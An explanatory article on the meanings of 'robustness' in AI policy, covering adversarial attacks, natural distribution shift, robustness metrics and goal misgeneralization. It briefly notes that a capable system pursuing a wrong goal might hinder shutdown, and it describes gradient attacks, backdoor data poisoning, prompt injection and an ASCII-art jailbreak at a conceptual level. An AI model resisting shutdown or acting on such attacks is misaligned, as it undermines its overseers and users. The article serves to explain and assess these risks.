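# What "robustness" means in AI policy texts: resistance to attacks, tolerance of changed conditions, and keeping the intended goal

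## Three different failures that are all called a lack of robustness

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to keep a stated property when a stated condition changes. A face-recognition program is robust in this sense if it still works in poor light, as is a spam filter that still catches spam after spammers change their wording. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and many standards and statements of principle contain similar language.

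Researchers have not settled on a meaning of "robustness" that policy could borrow. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe that the term is missing from the indexes of three of the most influential machine-learning textbooks. They find that researchers either define it narrowly, for one kind of disturbance, or leave its meaning open. As a result, quite different kinds of failure are all called a "lack of robustness", and telling them apart takes a little background on how AI systems learn.

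### How a system learns, and why use differs from training

Most current AI systems acquire their abilities through machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules its developers wrote for the task. These examples are called training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual method, deep learning. A deep learning model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. During training, the model receives an example and produces an output. If the output is wrong, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve the next attempt.

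Systems that act, such as robots and game-playing programs, often learn by reinforcement learning, in which developers score what the system does. A good outcome earns a numerical reward, and a bad one may bring a penalty. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards behaviour that collects more reward. No one writes a goal into the system. The procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well in the situations that happened to come up, so what the system learns depends heavily on those situations.

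Before release, developers test the model on data that they held back from training. Freiesleben and Grote explain that the result is a good estimate of how often the model will err later, provided that later data resemble the earlier data. Statisticians call this coming from the same distribution, which means that the same kinds of cases appear in about the same proportions.

That rarely stays true in real use. Hospitals buy new scanners, and their patients change. The symptoms of a disease can also change over time. A model that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from a dry cough and a lost sense of smell would have encountered variants by the end of 2022 in which those signs were less common. Freiesleben and Grote also describe a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists do. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade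 many of the images because the lighting in the clinics was poor. Researchers use the term "natural distribution shift" for differences like these, which nobody designed to cause failure.

### A delivery robot on three bad days

In an invented example, a company trains a robot to deliver parcels to people's homes. The robot earns a reward whenever it hands a parcel to the recipient, so the reward matches what the company wants. During training, the recipients always happen to be waiting at the front door. The robot becomes good at reading street signs, steering round bins and prams, and getting to the door. The company then puts it into service.

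On Monday, somebody has put a sticker on a street sign, with a pattern chosen to make the robot's vision system mistake the sign for a different one. The robot turns into the wrong street. Real vision systems have this weakness. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) cites the well-known finding that a small sticker on a stop sign can make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. AI agents that work with text are vulnerable to a similar attack called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and the agent reads them and acts against its user's intentions.

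On Tuesday, snow covers the kerbs. The robot loses track of its position and ends up in a drift two streets from the address, though nobody has tried to make it fail.

On Wednesday the weather is fine and the signs are clean, but the recipient is waiting at the garden gate. The robot drives past her without touching her, continues along the path and stops at the front door with the parcel still on board.

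Wednesday's failure also has a real counterpart. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and, like Wednesday's robot, ran competently to the end of the level. They counted these runs separately from those in which the program died or, like Tuesday's robot, got stuck.

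Only Monday's failure involves an adversary. The robot's competence breaks down at one sign on Monday and almost everywhere on Tuesday, but it is intact on Wednesday. The robot's goal explains only Wednesday's failure. A robot that had learned to look for recipients would still have misread the sign on Monday and got lost in the snow on Tuesday, but it would have stopped at the gate on Wednesday.

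The robot is the same all week, so if it aims at front doors on Wednesday, it presumably did so on Monday and throughout training. Nobody could have noticed then, because a recipient was standing at every door. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the dangerous kind of shift as one where most training situations do not separate the true goal from a proxy (something that goes together with the goal for the time being), but most situations in actual use do. Another ten thousand deliveries to front doors would not have helped the robot, because none of them would have rewarded one goal over the other.

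Wednesday's failure is called a lack of robustness partly because researchers have described such failures that way. Langosco and colleagues used the name "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper, before adopting "goal misgeneralization". Hornischer's list of what robustness covers includes a closely related problem, the learned shortcut. For example, a model may seem to recognise cows perfectly but have learned that grass predicts cows, so it fails on a cow standing anywhere else.

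Other classifications have no category for this case. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, repeats a well-known division of AI accidents into specification problems, where the objective does not match what people intended, and robustness problems, where capabilities fail under changed conditions. The company rewarded the right thing, so its specification was sound, and the robot's capabilities did not fail.

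### Robustness of what, to what, and within what tolerance

In ordinary speech a robust thing is just robust. Freiesleben and Grote give the examples of a person with a resilient immune system and a reliable coffee machine. They object that such talk leaves open the range of situations in which the thing has to hold up, and they replace it with an account in four parts. The target is what must stay stable. The modifier is what changes. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target further than the tolerance permits. In symbols, for every *m* in the domain *D*:

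*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α*

Here *T* is the target, *M* is the modifier, *α* is the tolerance, and *d* measures the distance between the target before and after the change. The expression "do(*M* = *m*)" means that someone sets the modifier to *m*, as in an experiment, rather than waiting for it to take that value.

The condition must hold for every *m*, so one bad case inside the domain breaks it, however unlikely. Stability is also relative to a starting point. A robot that never delivers anything has a stable delivery rate, so Freiesleben and Grote think the analysis is worthwhile only for models that already work well under training conditions. The right tolerance depends on the stakes, so they would allow much less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

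Finally, the domain cannot include every condition. Freiesleben and Grote note that any model's performance drops under some conditions. Hornischer proves a related limit using handwritten digits, and the same idea applies to street signs. Suppose a classifier counts as robust only if each of its verdicts stays the same under every change to the picture below some fixed size. Suppose also that a series of changes that small can turn any realistic picture into any other, with every picture along the way also realistic. If the classifier correctly identifies a stop sign, its verdict must stay the same after each change, so it will still be "stop" when the picture shows a speed limit sign. Only a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture could meet the requirement. To avoid this, Hornischer either lets the size of the tolerated change vary from picture to picture or requires stability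 only with some probability.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) builds on this account and reduces it to two questions for people who have to assess real products: robustness of what, and robustness to what? It too calls for a threshold for tolerable deviation, which adds a third question: within what tolerance? Other papers give nearly the same list. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) makes the measurement of robustness depend on a named performance indicator, a tolerance for changes in it, and the specific changes in data, model or use. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 74 earlier publications to work out what an auditor of robustness needs. It argues that a claim is ready to be checked only when it identifies the system, the behaviour,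 the conditions and the criterion for a pass.

For the delivery robot the answers might look like this (the figures are as invented as the robot).

| | Sticker | Snow | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of what (target) | Share of parcels that reach their recipients | Share of parcels that reach their recipients | The goal that the robot's behaviour pursues |
| To what (modifier) | The look of street signs | The weather | The place where the recipient waits |
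| Which changes count (domain) | Any sticker up to the size of a hand | Up to ten centimetres of snow | Anywhere on the recipient's property |
| Within what tolerance | At most 1 more failure per 100 deliveries | At most 5 more failures per 100 deliveries | None: where recipient and door are apart, the robot heads for the recipient |

The goal fits least well with the other two. Tamponi and colleagues treat robustness as robustness of performance, which they define, following an international standard, as how well a system carries out its intended tasks. That definition suits the stickers and the snow, but it works badly for the gate, whichever score the company picks. If the company counts parcels in recipients' hands, the score falls on both snowy days and gate days, and doesn't distinguish a robot that got lost from one that went exactly where it was heading. If it counts arrivals at the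 right address without a collision, which is a sensible measure for an engineer to use, Wednesday's score is good despite the failure at the gate.

Freiesleben and Grote are more permissive. They write that, in principle, the target can be anything in the process of building and using a model, so long as the modifier comes before it in that process. Their examples are performance, individual predictions, and the explanations that accompany predictions. They do not mention goals, and have little reason to, because their account deals with models that learn to predict labels. Treating a goal as the target therefore extends their scheme, though their definition seems to allow it.

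The formula is harder to apply to goals because it needs a distance. Two delivery rates differ by a number of percentage points, but there is no obvious way to measure how far "go to the front door" is from "go to the recipient". Observers also have to infer the goal from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several goals. The robot might be heading for the door, the doormat, or the end of the garden path. Langosco and colleagues ran into this with their game, where "run to the right" and "run to the wall" both explained what they saw, and they needed further experiments to favour the first. The table avoids this problem by including only cases in which the recipient and the door are in different places, and recording which one the robot approaches. This is a usable test, but it only separates the intended goal from the one proxy that somebody thought of.

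Even when robustness always means maintaining performance, a good result against one kind of problem is not evidence about another. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers from the same family of neural networks. One classifier detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers tested whether a model trained on images from a hospital in Shenzhen still worked on American ones. Both teams used the same standard measure of how well a classifier separates sick cases from healthy ones, before and after the attacks or the change of images. Both studied robustness, but a hospital could not learn from either result how that classifier would handle the problem tested in the other study.

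Even a single snowfall can change a robot's conditions in more than one way. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each step of a system's interaction with its surroundings into five components, any of which can change. These include the starting situation, how the system observes the world, and how the world responds to its actions. Snow on the camera lens changes what the robot observes, while ice under its wheels changes what happens when it brakes. A recipient at the gate changes only the starting situation. A robot that has passed a test with a dirty lens may therefore still slide into the road. Owotogbe and colleagues state the general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

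Suppose the company's brochure describes the robot as robust, or a law requires it to be. The company may have tested it with stickers, driven it through a winter, or had somebody stand at a gate. The word "robust" fits all three, so a reader who sees only that word can't tell which of them the company did.

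## Resistance to attacks and tolerance of natural change

The sticker that misled the delivery robot tested its adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs or data that someone has designed to make a system fail. The snow tested its natural robustness, or steady performance under natural distribution shift. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers commonly divide robustness into these two types.

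The two properties also need different mathematics, because an attacker searches for the worst case, while ordinary change brings a mixture of cases, most of them far from the worst. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), equates robustness with worst-case performance and accuracy with average-case performance. Natural robustness is also average-case performance, but under conditions that differ from those in training.

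### The worst input within a set distance

Suppose a model *f* receives an input *x*, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and the correct label is *y*. The loss, *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows as the answer gets worse. An attacker may add a change *δ* to the photograph, as long as the change is small. The worst-case loss is then

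max { *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) : ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* }

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) calls *ε* the perturbation budget. The whole expression is the highest loss that any permitted change can produce. A model is adversarially robust at *x*, for that budget, if this loss is low. To score a model on many photographs, researchers usually report the share it still classifies correctly under attack.

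The size of an attacker's change to an input is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used ℓ∞ limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255. If colour values run from 0 to 255, the larger limit lets an attacker shift every value by up to two steps, which few people would notice.

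Such small changes can do harm because their effects add up across many pixels. Take an invented classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.01, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Wang and colleagues derive that the best attack on classifiers of this kind changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, in a direction determined by the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01. The attack would therefore cause an error on a picture with a total of 0.5, though a tester could add random changes to that picture for years without seeing one.

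Deep networks are too complicated for the attacker to find the best change this way, so the attacker computes how the loss responds to each input value and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

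Neither search is sure to find the maximum, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. In one study, researchers got round 13 defences by designing attacks to fit each one.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, uses the same search. Developers attack the model while it is learning and train it on the altered examples with their correct labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, and it takes a lot of computation because each round of training needs new attacks. They list two alternatives that have also held up. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against changes within a certain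 distance of the input, though only for some inputs. Formal verification tries to prove properties of the network directly, but so far it requires too much computation for large models.

### Attacks on inputs, on training data and on the model

The worst-case formula assumes that the model is fixed and the attacker can change only its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack evasion. Besides the road-sign stickers, researchers have used printed glasses frames to fool face recognition. The attacker does not need to know how the model works. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and use that attack on the real target.

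Other attackers interfere before the model is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. One form of data poisoning plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a square of white pixels, to some training pictures so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The model can still perform well on everything else, including the developers' test set. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's weights. This can happen when many devices train a shared model together and one of them sends malicious updates, or when the supplier of a ready-made model tampers with it.

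A good score on the formula is weak evidence against either kind of poisoning. A bright white square changes a few pixels by far more than two steps out of 255, so a search within the budget would never try it. Many real evasion attacks also fall outside the budget. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, blurred or partly masked images, without optimising anything.

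A failure is adversarial if somebody chose the change to the picture for its effect on the detector. Blur also occurs unintentionally, so the altered picture alone isn't enough to tell whether a failure is adversarial.

The formula is also hard to apply to text, because it isn't obvious how far apart two prompts are. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters. The chatbot refuses a request that contains the plain word but answers one that contains the drawing. The two prompts differ in many characters but mean the same thing. For language models, the taxonomy therefore sorts attacks by the attacker's access rather than by distance. A user may write a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions, or an outsider may use prompt injection.

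NIST's taxonomy leaves out failures that happen without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. A company could work through all of it without learning how well its system performs in snow. The EU AI Act similarly puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity instead of robustness.

### Average performance under different conditions

For natural robustness there is no attacker, and the maximum gives way to an average:

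E [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Q*

The model, input, label and loss are as before. *P* is the distribution of cases in training, and *Q* is the distribution in the new conditions. E is the expected value, the average over a very long run of cases from *Q*. The model is robust to the shift from *P* to *Q* when its expected loss under *Q* is not much higher than under *P*.

The formula sets no limit on how far an individual picture may differ from the training pictures, so it covers a complete change of scenery. But it gives little weight to rare failures. If dirt on one street sign in 10,000 happens to fool the robot, the average hardly changes, even though an attacker who can reproduce that pattern of dirt could put it on every sign.

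Testers also need different evidence. A few thousand cases drawn at random from *Q* give a good estimate of the average, without any clever search. But these cases are hard to get, since a developer in one city may not yet have pictures from the next city.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that upgrades to a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or presentation of the images. In the simplest case, the images have a different contrast or resolution, but each patient's lungs and correct diagnosis are the same as before. Statisticians call this kind of change, where only the inputs differ, covariate shift.

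Now suppose the hospital keeps its old machine, but an outbreak raises the share of patients with tuberculosis from 2% to 10%. Diseased lungs look the same as before, but the model receives many more images of them. This change in how often each label occurs is called label shift.

A hospital could also adopt a stricter definition of the disease, so that a faint shadow no longer counts as a positive finding. The same image then has a different correct label. This change in the relation between inputs and labels is called concept shift. Later COVID-19 variants had a similar effect on models trained on the early symptoms.

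Each kind of change needs a different remedy. After a change of machine, developers can convert the new images to resemble the old ones or train on some new ones. After an outbreak, they may only need to adjust the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. After a change of definition, adding more of the old data would do harm because its labels are now wrong. Hospitals seldom change one thing at a time, and a new machine may well arrive together with a new group of patients.

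Using a model can also cause a shift. Nolte and colleagues cite film recommendation systems, where people's tastes change in response to the system's suggestions, which changes the data the system uses to make its next suggestions.

### The accuracy gap, and what it leaves open

Researchers usually measure resistance to attacks and tolerance of natural change in the same way. As Nolte and colleagues explain, they compare a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on changed data, which may contain attacks or come from a shifted distribution. They consider the model more robust if the gap between the two is smaller.

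Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first gets 80% of ordinary images and 75% of changed ones right, a gap of 5 percentage points. The second gets 90% and 76% right, a gap of 14 points. The first model is more robust by this measure, but the second is more accurate on both kinds of images, so a hospital choosing between them might reasonably buy the second.

The opposite mistake is to look only at accuracy on the changed data, and so credit a model with robustness when it is simply better all round. To avoid it, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness:

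*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on ordinary data, acc₂ is the accuracy on changed data, and *β* gives the accuracy on changed data expected from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. The estimate of *β* comes from models that nobody had specially hardened. To continue the example with invented figures, suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy on ordinary data typically fall to 70% on changed data, and those with 90% fall to 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4.

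A defence with a positive score may still not be useful, because it can lower accuracy on both the original and the changed data and still score positively if accuracy on the changed data falls less than expected. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is accuracy on the changed data with the defence minus accuracy without it. They consider a defence useful only when it improves both measures.

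All of this assumes that "accuracy" means the share of correct answers, which is only one way to measure performance. Take a model that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease. With the old machine, the model detects 90 of the 100 and raises 45 false alarms. With the new machine it detects only 60, and raises 24 false alarms. (These figures are invented.)

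| | Old machine | New machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all patients classified correctly | 94.5% | 93.6% | −0.9 points |
| Recall: share of sick patients detected | 90.0% | 60.0% | −30.0 points |
| Precision: share of alarms that are correct | 66.7% | 71.4% | +4.7 points |

With the new machine, the model misses 40 sick patients instead of 10. Accuracy barely changes, because nine in ten patients are healthy and the model now raises fewer false alarms about them. A manufacturer who reports accuracy can therefore call the model robust to the new machine, and one who reports precision can claim an improvement.

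The right metric depends on which errors are worse. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that picks out safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision because letting through one harmful video is worse than blocking several safe ones, while the shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. Nolte and colleagues note that a model may appear more robust under some metrics than under others, and point to research on fairness, where choosing flattering metrics is called "fairness hacking". They want technical standards and official guidelines to set out how providers should choose a metric. Until those exist, a buyer who reads that a model "lost less than one point" should ask which metric the seller used.

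### Whether one property brings the other

A company that has made its robot resistant to sticker attacks may hope that the robot can also handle snow. That would be convenient, because testers can create attacks on a computer but have to wait for winter to test the robot in real snow.

Taori and colleagues tested this hope on image classifiers in 2020. They evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. The models were built for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers use as a common benchmark. They included 78 ordinary models, 86 that their developers had tried to make robust, for instance by adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data than usual.

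Some of the conditions were artificial, including attacks with small budgets and 38 kinds of corruption, such as simulated fog, blur and damage from file compression. Others used unmodified photographs that differed from ImageNet's. The most important was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had assembled to reproduce the original test set. All 78 ordinary models did worse on the new photographs, although people classify both sets about equally well.

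Models with high effective robustness under artificial changes did not reliably have high effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A model's resistance to attacks was therefore practically no help in predicting how it would handle fresh photographs, and its resistance to corruptions, which at least imitate natural change, was only slightly more useful.

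Most hardening techniques brought little or no benefit on the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. The best such model lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with a normal loss of 8.6, and another, trained on 300 times the usual amount of data, showed no improvement.

Adversarial training did help in some cases. One test used neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but which classifiers often label differently. Adversarially trained models did better than expected by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, since the difference between two such frames is more like the small changes in the worst-case formula than a change of scene is. But the models mostly gained consistency rather than accuracy. Among models of one common design, those with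 adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames of the first set than those without it, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

The result was better on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, where one adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. In the 2020 findings, then, resistance to attacks sometimes carried over to natural changes, but unreliably and often not at all.

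That study is now old for this field, but a larger one has since covered much of the same ground. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 image models on nine qualities, three of them forms of robustness. It scored each form as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. Resistance to attacks had a correlation of 0.01 with robustness to corruptions and −0.08 with robustness to images from other domains, such as sketches and silhouettes. These results on attacks agree with the earlier study's, despite five years of new models.

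For corruptions, the correlation with the other domains was 0.80, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues had found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because three of the five sets of images from other domains were stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes, and Taori and colleagues had counted stylised pictures as an artificial change. Dividing by ordinary accuracy also corrects less for a model's general quality than effective robustness does, so some of the 0.80 may only reflect that better models tend to do better on both. Still, the higher figure is a reason not to judge every artificial test by the 0.24 alone.

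Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models were more robust to other domains than their ordinary counterparts. The correlation across all 326 models can still be close to zero because those models differ in many other ways. Larger training sets, for example, improved most of the qualities but made transformers, a widely used type of network, less resistant to attacks.

The improvement comes with a caveat, since adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy, and a ratio can rise when its denominator falls. A model that goes from 80% on ordinary images and 40% on sketches to 64% and 36% has improved its ratio from 0.50 to 0.56, and it gets fewer sketches right than before. (These figures are again invented.)

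There is also no general theoretical guarantee that training a model to resist attacks will improve its tolerance of natural change. Using an idealised classifier and synthetic data, Wang and colleagues show that training on attacked examples can strengthen or weaken this tolerance. It weakens when the training makes the model rely more on misleading features.

### Where current models stand

Resistance to attacks remains an unsolved problem. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) describe deep learning for vision as still vulnerable, with adversarial training as the leading defence. They trained 36 image models and found that attacks developed against adversarially trained models transferred to other models more effectively than attacks developed against ordinary ones. A developer who publishes an adversarially trained model may therefore help attackers create more effective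 attacks on other developers' models, and testing the published model's own accuracy under attack would not reveal this.

Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that the available defences against prompt injection do not fully protect language models. They suggest that designers assume such attacks will sometimes succeed and limit the damage, for instance by dividing the work between several models with different permissions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they also cite a theoretical result that applies to any generation of model. If a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Testing and training can make those prompts harder to find.

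*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November 2026, measures how steadily language models perform under small, harmless changes. The researchers gave 18 models easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Questions within a family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but are equally difficult. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

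The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The models also differed more on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries (97.8% against 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (92.4% against 63.0%). Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall, and almost all the rest comes from wrong answers.

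Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that much of this widening is arithmetic, because one wrong answer in sixteen makes the whole family count as failed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a success rate of 97.8% per answer would give it about a 70% chance of getting all sixteen right. It does far better because its errors cluster on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never answers correctly, and half from questions that it answers correctly only some of the time.

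Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in the same family. For the twelve best models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four questions, often the same one for models from different companies. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three. A tester who had picked only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

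These results fit neither formula neatly. Nobody computed the variants to defeat a particular model, as an attacker would, but they aren't a random sample of everyday questions either, because the test includes only those that at least one of an earlier panel of models had got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after question collection ended, so the selection wasn't aimed at them, but it still makes the test harder than ordinary use. The scores measure how steady a model is on questions of a kind known to cause trouble, so 85.8% is not an estimate of a model's reliability at work.

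That kind of difficulty also does not necessarily last. Taori and colleagues tested models on a set of natural photographs that other researchers had chosen because one model misclassified them. Among models more accurate than that one, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs came with a gain of at least eight points on the selected ones.

Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following families from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual ones only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle with a changed key condition.

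## Objective robustness: keeping the intended goal in new conditions

Objective robustness is the ability to keep pursuing the intended objective (the goal the designers meant the system to pursue) in new conditions. Capability robustness is the ability to stay competent in new conditions, whatever goal the system pursues. An image classifier that mislabels a blurred photograph has performed its intended task badly. A system that acts can also fail in objective robustness by competently pursuing the wrong goal, as the delivery robot did when it drove past the recipient at the gate.

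Capability and objective robustness differ in what a system must keep when conditions change: its abilities or its intended goal. An attack or a natural change such as snowfall could damage either one, because the distinction between adversarial and natural robustness concerns only where the change comes from.

### Two axes instead of one scale

Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity: how much performance remains after conditions change. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed splitting it into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", with alignment meaning that the system's goal matches the one its designers trained it for. Mikulik was working with colleagues on mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for actions serving some internal objective. Training selects such a system for good results, so Mikulik expects it to behave well in familiar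 situations. In an unfamiliar one, it may break, or it may competently achieve something its designers did not train it to do.

On a single scale, a system that becomes totally confused in new conditions and one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal both score low. If competence and keeping the intended goal are measured separately, more robustness is no longer always better, because competence in new conditions is only worth having if the goal is still right. Mikulik suggests that for some systems people might prefer total confusion to skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. A capable enough system with the wrong goal might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down.

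*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a program did worse when it skilfully pursued the wrong goal than when it failed to function. The program moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it is not given at the start. Each correct visit earns a reward and each wrong one a penalty. During training, a partner that visits the spheres in the correct order often leads the way, and the program learns to follow it. In one test, the new partner always went to the wrong sphere. The program skilfully avoided the obstacles and followed this partner from one penalty to the next, although it could observe its own rewards. In another test, the program's view was turned upside down, and it got stuck in one place. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1, while following the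 bad partner earned a heavily negative score.

Mikulik acknowledges that two axes are less practical than a single scale. Researchers can measure the performance gap for a single scale, but nobody had an equivalent measure for each axis. In the discussion below *2-D Robustness*, one reader proposed a way to measure capability alone. Researchers would infer a goal from the system's behaviour in the new conditions, train a fresh system to pursue that goal equally well, and count the training steps this takes. The hard part is inferring the goal, which the proposal assumes researchers can do.

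### How the failure got its present name

Langosco and colleagues trace the term "objective robustness failure" to Evan Hubinger, who used it in 2020. In his scheme, a system's behavioural objective is the goal its behaviour appears to pursue. The system is capability robust if it does well by that objective even in new conditions. It is objective robust if pursuing that objective without mistakes would give results that are acceptable by the standard of the objective used in training.

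Because this test assumes perfect execution, a robot's clumsiness doesn't affect the result. A robot that aims to reach recipients passes no matter how often it gets stuck in snow, while one that aims to reach front doors fails.

In this scheme, a system needs both kinds of robustness to behave well overall, along with a training objective that captures what people want, as the delivery company's did.

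In the 2021 workshop paper *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey used Hubinger's term for what they called the first explicit demonstrations of the failure. The team later adopted Shah and colleagues' term, "goal misgeneralization", to avoid having two names for the same phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. A system with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward while behaving in an unwanted way, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward used to train it.

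The word "robustness" thus dropped out of the name, but Shah and colleagues still classify goal misgeneralization as one kind of robustness failure. Someone who searches the technical literature for "robustness" today may miss much of this work.

### A definition that compares two explanations

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They make "appears" precise by comparing two explanations of the system's behaviour, one in which it is an agent that chooses actions to reach a goal and another in which it is a device that follows fixed rules without a goal.

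Let *τ* (tau) be a trajectory, the full record of the situations the system met and the actions it took. The first step is to list possible goals *R* and give each a prior probability *η*(*R*), a judgement of how plausible that goal is before anyone has seen the behaviour. The second is to work out how likely an agent with each goal would be to produce *τ*. Weighting these likelihoods by the priors and adding them up gives the agent mixture:

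*P*(*τ* | agent) = Σ *P*(*τ* | *R*) · *η*(*R*), summed over all goals *R*

The device mixture has the same form, with possible sets of fixed rules *d* in place of goals:

*P*(*τ* | device) = Σ *P*(*τ* | *d*) · *η*(*d*), summed over all rule sets *d*

A system undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behavior there, averaged over its trajectories, is better explained as pursuing a goal (the "agent mixture") than as mechanically responding to inputs (the "device mixture").

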